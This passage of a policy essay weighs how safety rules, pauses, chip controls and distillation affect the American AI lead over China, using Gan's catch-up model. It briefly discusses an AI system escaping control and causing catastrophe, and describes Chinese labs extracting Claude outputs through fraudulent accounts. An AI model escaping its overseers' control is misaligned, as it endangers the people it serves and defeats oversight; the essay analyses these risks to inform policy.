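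Most careful estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. Wang estimates six to nine. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a wider range of three to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Eight months is a reasonable central figure, and four is a cautious one.

That is less than half the lead in compute. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) attributes the difference to two practices that let Chinese developers stay close: using American chips they are not supposed to have, and distillation.

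### The lead in use

No evaluator has estimated in months how far America leads in industrial or military use, and the evidence is mixed. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models were cheap, customisable and close to the frontier in performance. According to the translated CNAS report, Chinese models cost as little as one seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. Anthropic replies that businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, which is compatible with the committee's finding. American companies also invest far more. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, as Brookings notes, whereas Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

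Anthropic writes that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. CNAS thinks that Chinese models can help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. Alexander expects China to do best in applications because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing.

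A limit on training would do little to this lead, since companies could go on selling and using the models they have. Parrack's version of pacing caps the compute that laboratories spend on research and leaves deployment alone. The United States could then run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good. Rules about use could reduce the lead more. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, under which any school, hospital or business that makes decisions with AI must check every year for algorithmic discrimination. He argues that a giant AI company barely notices such a rule, but a small business may decide not to use AI at all. Estimates of training compute would not capture that effect.

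### What disclosure and testing rules would cost

Alexander tried to estimate the cost of the 2025 AI safety bills, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if a model could do either.

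He first estimated the cost of testing. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, spend by his estimate $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company doing its own. He expected OpenAI's next large training run to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing adds 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs once everything was included. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next. If training costs 2% more, a developer can afford a model only 1/1.02 times as large, so the tenfold advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

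In time, using Emberson's growth rate, 1% to 2% of compute is worth three to six days.

Several of the inputs have changed in a year. Starting from a ratio of seven, the same rules leave about 6.9. A more serious problem is that Alexander compared all of America's compute with all of China's, even though several American companies divide America's compute between them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and losing 2% of its compute would reduce that to about 3.4. He also thinks that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split their work perfectly in parallel. That implies research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so losing 2% of the compute would slow research by about 1%.

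Alexander also treated a pause as a remote prospect that most of its supporters wanted only under a treaty. His 2% figure doesn't cover the waiting periods that Amodei and others now propose for American companies.

New evidence of setbacks also favours regulation. Alexander assumed that safety work would shorten the lead, although he suspected that it might also prevent setbacks. By October 2026, Parrack could cite failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Alexander estimated that testing would take less than a week, so it would save time overall if it prevented a single week-long stoppage. The setbacks show that going as fast as possible also causes delays, but they don't prove that the testing in these bills would have prevented them.

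Opponents can reply that small rules add up. Alexander supposed for the sake of argument that his estimate was off by a factor of ten and that there would be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 1% to the cost of training would set American developers back about a month. If each added 10%, together they would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, cut a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold and set developers back nearly ten months, which is longer than the whole lead in models. The objection is right in principle, but it depends on rules far more expensive than any in the bills he priced.

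They can also answer that even a cheap test can hold up an expensive model until the result comes in. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the American government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. If an approval rule stopped a company's research for that long, the loss would be at least three times Alexander's estimate for the whole package. The June shutdown mainly kept customers from using the models, so the loss was more of revenue than of research time. Still, a fair estimate of any testing rule's effect has to count the days of blocked work separately from the price of the tests.

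### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

Amodei's November plan would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. During the wait, its researchers could keep working with the older model, so they would lose only the extra speed the stronger one would have given them.

If research goes s times as fast with a new model as with the old one, a company that waits w days to use the new model loses w × (1 − 1/s) days of work at the new speed. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it loses 20 to 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 40 to 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. The company loses the full 60 to 90 days only if it can do nothing useful without the new model.

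The wait would therefore use up little of the lead while AI is a modest help to researchers, and much more once AI does most of the research. Companies would also have to wait again for every much stronger model. Two waits a year, with a tripling each time, would use up 80 to 120 days of the lead annually, so an eight-month lead would last two to three years if Chinese companies kept up their present pace. Under Amodei's own condition, that American companies should slow down only within the limits of their lead, they would then have to stop waiting or extend the lead.

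Faster research also makes each month of lead more valuable. If AI doubled the rate of progress, an eight-month lead would contain as much improvement as a 16-month lead does today, and a 90-day delay would give up twice as much progress as it does now. This is the best reason for opponents of restraint to resist even short delays near the time when AI speeds up research that much.

Parrack draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He argues that as AI takes over research, research speed depends more directly on compute, and America has most of the compute. A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival could stop completely for 90 days and then regain its former lead in about 100 days. But UK AISI found that the American lead shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, at least in hacking, although a speed advantage that large should have made it grow quickly. Either the 1.9 is too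 high or Chinese companies have been making up the difference by copying. If they have been copying, America could rely on its compute to win back lost time only if it also made copying harder.

### What a one-year pause would cost

A unilateral pause of a year is longer than any current estimate of the lead in models except the very top of the CNAS range. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an eight-month American lead would become a four-month Chinese one. (Whether they could keep that pace with no new American models to learn from is a separate question, and it decides how much longer the catch-up time is than the lead.)

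America would keep its lead in compute if a pause covered only training, because its companies could go on building data centres and resume training with several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. A pause that also stopped construction would reduce the lead far more. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold during the year and America's did not grow, America would go from having nine times as much compute as China to 2.7 times as much. China's compute would probably not grow that fast on its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Horinger to expand by only about three quarters by early 2028.

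Measured against the lead in models, the costs are:

| Policy | Time lost | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing rules that cost 1–2% of compute | 3–6 days | 1–2% | 2–5% |
| One wait of 60–90 days, when the new model would speed research up 1.5 times | 20–30 days | 8–12% | 16–25% |
| One wait of 60–90 days with no useful work in the meantime | 60–90 days | 25–37% | 49–74% |
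| One-year pause | 365 days | 150% | 300% |

The figures for disclosure rules are based on the assumption that models improve in step with compute. If progress depends partly on things other than compute, the rules would reduce the American lead even less.

Premise 1 is therefore false for the disclosure and testing laws that people most often use it against, unless those laws block work for weeks at a time. It is true for a unilateral one-year pause. Whether it is true for a waiting period depends on how often the period recurs, how much of the research AI is doing, and which estimate of the lead is right. Some people who worry about China accept a slowdown on conditions. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which opposed a moratorium in 2025, calls for Washington to seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return.

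### Chip exports and smuggling

Washington's decisions about chips can change the lead much more than a testing rule can. The Institute for Progress, the think tank from which Alexander took his figures, projected that without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten. If Washington also allowed the chip exports then under discussion, it would fall to about two. By the same conversion as before, the drop from ten to two would shorten the lead by about 16 months, compared with three to six days for the safety bills.

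In December 2025, the month after he wrote, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is much better than what China can make in quantity, though it is not Nvidia's best. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that a hypothetical three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

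Rhodium projects, more recently, that the American advantage in compute in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington withdrew the H200 licences, stopped smuggling and policed the renting of chips abroad. That doubling is worth about seven months of growth in compute, which is longer than two 90-day stoppages. A government that wanted both a waiting period and a lead could try to use the advantage gained from these controls to make up for the delay, as Amodei proposes, although a one-month lead in compute does not translate exactly into a one-month lead in model quality.

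The benefit of strict controls shrinks if China learns to make good chips at scale. If Chinese production grows slowly, Rhodium expects an American advantage in 2030 of 17 to one under strict controls and five to one under a permissive policy. If it grows fast, the expected advantage is five to one under strict controls and three to one under a permissive policy.

Existing chip controls have leaked badly. Anthropic's paper cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in south-east Asian data centres. That was legal because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Pensalwar (2026) argues in *The China syndrome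 threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* that Congress should go further than the chip controls it is preparing.

Anthropic believes that closing these channels and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That range is a goal, though people sometimes quote it as the current lead, which the same paper puts at "at least several months". A two-year lead would leave much more room for restraint, since a one-year pause would use up only half of it. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its forecast against Rhodium's.

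### Do the people who invoke China apply the premise consistently?

Anyone who thinks a few days' delay is too much to risk should also oppose selling China the chips it lacks. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have instead favored selling them. His main example is David Sacks, who worked to loosen export controls while he was White House AI czar. Trump has been similarly inconsistent. He allowed the H200 sales, and nine months later he cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

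Others are consistent. Amodei asks for strict controls along with the slowdown he proposes, and Bessent has also acted on chips. Rhodium reports that Bessent pressed for action against Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and that his Treasury directed the November rule.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, defended chip sales to China by arguing that export controls push it to become self-sufficient faster, whereas sales keep it dependent on American technology. Alexander replies that Beijing has wanted its own chip industry for years and will build one whether or not it can buy from Nvidia. He adds that anyone who thinks a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers stronger should welcome safety rules, which by the same reasoning would strengthen American engineers. Even if Huang is right, his policy gives up some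 of today's lead in return for influence later. Someone who accepts that trade agrees that a good enough purpose justifies giving up months of lead, and can object to a safety rule only by arguing that safety is a worse purpose or that the rule would not achieve it.

None of this makes premise 1 false, since inconsistent people can still be right about the lead. The same test applies to advocates of restraint. Anyone who opposes H200 sales because they would shorten America's lead by many months cannot consistently call months of lead unimportant when discussing a year-long pause.

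## Could China overtake a United States that slowed down?

Whether China could overtake a paused United States depends on how fast Chinese developers could go with no new American models to learn from. American companies and officials often say that Chinese developers have kept up by copying American models. If so, the Chinese developers would slow down as well, and China might not be able to take the lead as premise 2 requires.

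*America First* points out that the same people sometimes claim both that China advances by copying and that it would overtake a slower United States. Both claims can be true if Chinese companies copy a great deal but could still do enough research on their own. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and the essay's evidence on this was little more than some social-media posts and a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech. AI Futures counts the copying as a reason for the United States to act first, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal and weaker algorithms to steal.

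### What Chinese companies take from American models

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Anthropic traced some 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the areas where it later reported the best results for its Kimi K3 model. Just Security reports that, the same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits and were harvesting its models' outputs.

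The accusations continued after K3 came out in July. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that he had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In September OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

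Counts of queries show that Chinese companies wanted the outputs, but not how much they gained from them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the gain directly for a small open model with three billion parameters. On a test of simple maths problems, the untrained model scored under 1%. Training on questions and answers raised that to 3%, while training on the written-out reasoning of American models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder maths test, the reasoning added little. The model scored 11% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12% and 16% after training on the reasoning. Copied reasoning can therefore help a lot on one task and very little on another, but K3 is about a thousand times larger than the model tested, so these numbers can't be assumed to apply to it.

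The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A country that could only distil might catch up with a leader that had stopped, but it would then have no stronger model to distil.

### What Chinese companies could do without them

The people who describe the training process in most detail think distillation matters less than the accusations suggest. According to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, copied outputs mostly enter at an intermediate stage, when a developer trains a model on perhaps a million worked examples. The model then goes through a long stretch of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. This later stage contributes more to a model's final ability than it used to, so the copied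 examples contribute less. The strongest model is also often not the best one to copy from. Lambert thinks copying helps most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics.

He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected K3. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, disagrees. He believes Moonshot did distil from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, but that this is far from a full explanation of K3. According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the AI researcher Michiel Bakker also found that distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

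Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that cutting Chinese companies off from American models would hamper them much. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and examples copied from another model only help it get started. While developing R1, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without such examples, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts to write worked examples, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese companies, which copy because it is cheaper, could not do the same. His company, Zyphra, also distils from other models, so he has an interest in playing the practice down, but the R1 experiment he describes is published.

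Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

Chinese models do worse on long tasks than on short ones, which is some evidence for heavier dependence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that imitating another model's behaviour is known to work badly over long tasks, because a copy that drifts off course has few examples of how to recover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at hacking. But a model could have the same weakness without copying if its developer had too little compute for reinforcement learning.

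China also has a large research base of its own. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that it publishes more AI research than any other country. After Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and fine-tuning only some of their parameters. The timing is consistent with the restrictions causing the shift, though Jin and colleagues claim only an association. American laboratories have also adopted Chinese techniques, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

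Publishing many papers is different from opening new research directions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. Laboratories with less compute can reproduce such advances, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect them to make new ones faster.

Reproducing an advance does not always require access to the model. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release proved that the approach worked at scale, which told competitors where to direct their efforts, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. A crackdown on distillation would not have prevented that. Even if Beren is right that Chinese companies could do without the outputs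 of American models, a halt to American research could still slow them, because it would also deprive them of papers, experienced staff and proof that an idea is worth pursuing. Premise 2 depends on the total effect of diffusion, which nobody has measured.

How much a policy slows diffusion also depends on what it restricts. If American companies kept new models private for longer, they could continue their research while giving rivals less to copy. A rule barring companies from using their newest models for their own research would have nearly the opposite effect. AI Futures expects that companies would then release models to the public before using them for research. Chinese companies could distil an American model, or use it to speed up their own research, while its maker was still waiting for permission to use it for research.

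### Why closing a six-month lead can take a year

The lead measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking measure with the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. AI Futures estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms.

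Gan, whose model entered the discussion of the premises earlier, works out how the two numbers fit together. He divides the follower's progress into two parts:

**follower's monthly progress = a + δ × gap**

The follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its progress. Diffusion adds a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap, so the follower learns more slowly from the leader as it catches up.

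Suppose the gap is 100 points on a capability scale and the lead is six months. A follower that keeps pace must gain 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 points a month. If diffusion supplies 80% of that, it adds 13.3 points and the follower's own research adds 3.3. Diffusion then closes 13.3% of the gap each month, so δ is 0.133.

If the leader halts, the follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, but it slows as the gap narrows and there is less to copy. It closes 69 of the 100 points in the first six months and takes another six to close the remaining 31. By the end, it is gaining little more than the 3.3 points a month from its own research.

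In general the gap shrinks at the rate a + δ × gap, and solving for the moment it reaches zero gives the catch-up time T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example, u is 13.3 ÷ 3.3, or 4, so the catch-up time is ln(5) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. The lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed before the halt, so the catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u times as long as the lead. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lead.

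Applying the formula to other leads and shares gives these catch-up times, in months:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

This version assumes a constant research speed. In Gan's full model, progress accelerates as compute grows and as AI does more of the research, but the results hardly change. With a six-month lead, the catch-up time is 12 months if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, 9.1 months at 61%, 7.6 months at 41%, and six months at zero.

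### How much of Chinese progress is copied?

Gan calculated the 81% from two AI Futures figures, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, by solving for the share of Chinese progress that must come from diffusion for the two to be consistent. The share changes greatly if the lead is a little longer or shorter. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion supplies 94% of Chinese progress if the lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight. AI Futures gave the lead and the catch-up time as its own estimates in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals it put together in less than a week.

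A rough check against compute suggests that 81% is too high. In Gan's central case, a Chinese programme working alone would move at only 13% of the speed of an American one with equally good models. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a programme that slow would have only 1.7% of America's compute. China has between a seventh and a ninth of America's compute, which by the same rule gives 33% to 38% of American speed. At that speed, Gan's model gives a diffusion share of about half and a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Comparing single companies, as Parrack does, raises the speed to about 53% and cuts the catch-up time to around seven months.

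The check assumes that Chinese companies devote the same share of their compute to research as American ones do, and use it equally well. If they waste more of it, the copied share is higher. But the result is consistent with Beren and Lambert's view that Chinese companies do much of the work themselves. With an eight-month lead instead of six, similar assumptions give a catch-up time of roughly nine to 11 months.

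On these figures, China probably could catch up during a one-year American pause, though later than the lead alone suggests and perhaps only near the end. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would be too short, even if China copied nothing.

### How slowly can the leader go?

Most proposals would slow American developers without stopping them, and the same equation applies. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research moves it forward at speed a, the gap approaches (v − a) ÷ δ. The gap never reaches zero as long as v is at least as large as a. If v is smaller, the follower overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes first.

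In the example, the leader could slow from 16.7 points a month to 3.3, a fifth of its present speed, without being overtaken. If diffusion supplied only 40% of the follower's progress, the leader would have to maintain at least three fifths of its present speed.

Suppose the leader in the original example halves its speed. As the gap shrinks from 100 points towards 37.5, diffusion weakens until the follower is also moving at half its old speed. This was the hope in *America First*, that a country could slow the whole world by slowing itself. In the model, this works if the leader stays above the threshold and is willing to lose much of its advantage. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to about seven, which leaves less time for a pause later, when AI models are more powerful.

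In the full model, Gan expresses the threshold as a share of compute. At full speed, the American laboratories use half their compute to make models more capable, but they need to use only 0.86% for this to keep the lead indefinitely. If they use 0.5% and devote a quarter of their compute to safety research, the follower overtakes them after about 20 months.

The 0.86% is so low because Gan assumes a very weak follower. Under his assumptions, a leader with equally good models stays ahead if it uses at least as much compute for research as the follower does. At the compute ratios above, American laboratories would have to keep roughly 6% to 14% of their compute for research. AI Futures proposes to leave them 5%, with 70% going to customers and 25% to safety research whose results they must publish. It assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another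 5% of compute would. That brings the total to 10%, which is within the range but leaves little margin.

A leader that is overtaken can also still win the race. Gan simulates a leader that halts for three years while the follower carries on. The follower passes it after 12 months, but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader's stock of compute keeps growing during the halt, and when it restarts it still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, before the follower does. A follower with more compute of its own would get further in those three years. Even so, someone who fears only the arrival of the most powerful systems has less reason to fear a temporary Chinese lead than someone who thinks China would use that lead at once.

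### Which kinds of restraint reduce the danger?

Gan also estimates the chance of catastrophe under different American policies while the follower races. His simulation starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses experts in every field, a period of 18 months at full speed. The danger in any month depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, and accumulated safety research reduces it. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

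The model gives these probabilities of a catastrophe caused by either country:

| American policy while the follower races | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Fixed monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
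| 25% of compute to safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of compute to research, 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

Two of the rules are worse than racing, because they slow American companies mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The monthly limit on risk raises total risk from 80% to 97%, and the follower's contribution from 13 percentage points to 47.

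This result is awkward for AI Futures, which considers a limit on risk the best kind of regulation because it slows companies late, when models are powerful enough to help with safety. The limit AI Futures favors is more flexible than the one Gan tested, since regulators would loosen it if China sped up. AI Futures also concedes that it may be better to slow down earlier, at lower levels of capability, while American companies cannot prevent theft and distillation of their models.

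The 12-month pause works much better because it comes at the start and the laboratories spend it on safety. When they restart, they have more compute and know far more about controlling their models. If they spend the pause serving customers instead, the danger falls only to 71% and the United States loses the lead. Even when they spend it on safety, the pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up, so the two are level when it ends. A follower that needed only eight or nine months, as the compute check suggests, would overtake before the pause ended.

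The 29% figure depends most on the assumption that once one country finishes, the other country's AI is no longer a danger, for example because the American system can defend the world against a Chinese one that has escaped control. If the Chinese programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

An AI that can end the danger from every rival system is close to decisive in the sense of premise 3. Critics of racing who doubt that a lead would be decisive therefore can't rely on the 29% figure. Opponents of the pause who believe in decisive leads should take the 29% figure more seriously than the 94% figure.

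Sharing safety research would help if both countries run to completion. If the follower learned from its own safety work as fast as the leader does, the figure after a pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it still learned more slowly but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure after a pause would be 47%, while the figure for a race would still be 94%. American laboratories could publish much of that research without an agreement with Beijing, though they could not make Chinese companies use it.

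None of these percentages is a forecast, and they deserve less confidence than the reasons why some policies beat others. The 18-month timetable and the 75% chance of catastrophe from American development alone come from the same AI Futures post, which offers them as examples. The post also gives the estimate that regulation could lower that chance to about 40%, which Gan used to work out how much safety research helps. When he doubled the timetable to 36 months, the chance of catastrophe under the best unilateral pause rose from 29% to 49%, compared with 87% for racing.

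### Does racing widen the lead?

If the follower slows down when the leader does, it should also speed up when the leader does, because the leader's advances show it what to build. Arbel and Tokson argue that this has happened repeatedly. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI's success with o1 opened the way for DeepSeek's R1. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

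They acknowledge exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. These have stayed in a few hands for decades because making them takes enormous investment and practical knowledge that engineers cannot get from a paper. AI research spreads more easily, but the compute it depends on looks more like those exceptions.

If the leader permanently doubles its speed in the example where diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, Gan's equation shows the capability gap eventually growing from 100 points to 225, and the catch-up time from 12 months to 17. But the follower also ends up moving twice as fast, because it has more to copy, so the lead in months rises only from 6 to 6.75. The lead can never exceed 1 ÷ δ, or 7.5 months, however fast the leader goes.

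With a diffusion share of 40%, the same doubling lengthens the lead from six months to ten and a half. The less the follower copies, therefore, the more time the leader gains by racing and loses by slowing down. If an official says that Chinese companies merely copy American models, that is a reason to think that racing gains little time and slowing down loses little.

The United States could also lengthen the catch-up time by making copying harder. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the United States uses all the extra time to pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, still assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds a month and a half and lowers the chance to 24%. American companies already throttle accounts that seem to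 be extracting outputs automatically, and they disrupt networks of intermediaries that hide users' identities.

The equation doesn't account for theft, and a stolen model would close the gap at once. AI Futures thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so the United States might keep a longer lead by using a slowdown to improve security than by racing.

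## Would China press ahead if the United States held back?

China could probably catch up during a one-year American pause, but only if it kept developing its own AI. Judging by the evidence, Chinese companies would probably continue at about their present pace. The Chinese government shows little sign of preparing to race to superintelligence, and so far no sign that it would slow down because American companies had.

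### Four possible responses

China could carry on as before, speed up to exploit the gap, relax because American pressure had eased, or slow down in response to American restraint. Gan's equation gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Suppose the American lead is eight months, and half of China's progress comes from diffusion and half from its own research. The changes in research speed below are illustrative.

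| Chinese response to an American halt | Change in China's own research speed | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 50% faster | 8 |
| Carries on | None | 11 |
| Relaxes | 25% slower | 14 |
| Slows down in return | 50% slower | 18 |

If China carries on, premise 2 holds only for pauses of about a year or more. If China speeds up, somewhat shorter pauses become risky too. If it relaxes, the United States could pause for a year and still be ahead. That would also mean American racing had been causing some of the Chinese effort that Americans give as their reason to race. If China slows down in return, this weakens the argument most, because by racing the United States would give up a chance to make both countries safer.

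A sprint would be hard for China to carry out. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, going 50% faster takes 2.25 times as much research compute. Chinese companies could get some of the extra compute from chips that now serve their customers, but the government could not supply many more chips within a year.

### What the government says it wants

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI probably had this plan in mind in 2025 when it warned that the Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. The plan is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead. But it predates ChatGPT, and China could meet the plan's targets for research and industry without building superhuman AI.

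The State Council's AI Plus initiative, set out in August 2025, is mostly about getting people to use AI. It covers science, manufacturing, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council wants the adoption rate of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, describes Chinese policy as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Brookings, 2026). He means that Beijing takes AI very seriously but wants it mainly in factories, hospitals, drug research and government offices, much as it once wanted computers and the internet there. The strategy seems to be working. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, June 2026) reported that technology executives and investors thought China was ahead in getting AI applications to ordinary users.

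R. David Edelman, a former Obama official who spoke alongside Chan, agrees that China is pursuing applications while American laboratories pursue AGI. But he also thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", whereas in the United States it serves more to justify policies. China's focus on applications therefore does not rule out a strong desire to come first.

Spending figures point the same way. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's three-year, $53 billion plan with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The third phase of the Chinese state's semiconductor fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is less than the four American companies planned to spend in an average month of 2026, although the fund pays for chip manufacturing and they are mostly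 buying data centres. China's chip spending shows how badly it wants to escape American export controls, but not what it wants the chips for, since a country that puts AI in every factory needs them too.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese founders have larger ambitions than the government's plans suggest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Alibaba has presented its investment as a step toward superintelligence. Chan acknowledges that some founders talk this way but thinks AGI is mostly not their overriding goal. Still, Moonshot trained the enormous Kimi K3 while Chinese companies were short of compute, which would be an odd choice if it only wanted cheap applications.

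The companies also worry about each other. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on a chip, and he expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He keeps working for the same reason Americans give, that "if we don't build it, they will." If he slacked off or even sabotaged the training, he argues, other companies' models would still advance and end his career.

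Liu also holds a version of premise 4. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he compares this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but she found that Chinese technical communities overwhelmingly supported his blog post, and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. This is one post rather than a survey, but engineers who see their work as a defence against Anthropic would be unlikely to stop because Anthropic had paused, and some might see the pause as an opportunity.

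Premise 2 can therefore be true even if the Chinese government isn't determined to build superintelligence. Chinese companies that kept developing AI for profit or from fear of their competitors would pass a halted America just as soon as companies that wanted to help Beijing rule the world. China's preference for applications is evidence against a sprint to superintelligence and may affect what China would do with a lead, but China could take the lead without sprinting.

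Chinese AI may also come to serve different purposes than it does today. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that China's leading developers are all civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. A year later, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese military was buying DeepSeek's models. Both claims could be true, since an army can buy civilian products. A developer's civilian aims therefore offer only limited reassurance.

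### Does China lack the ambition or the chips?

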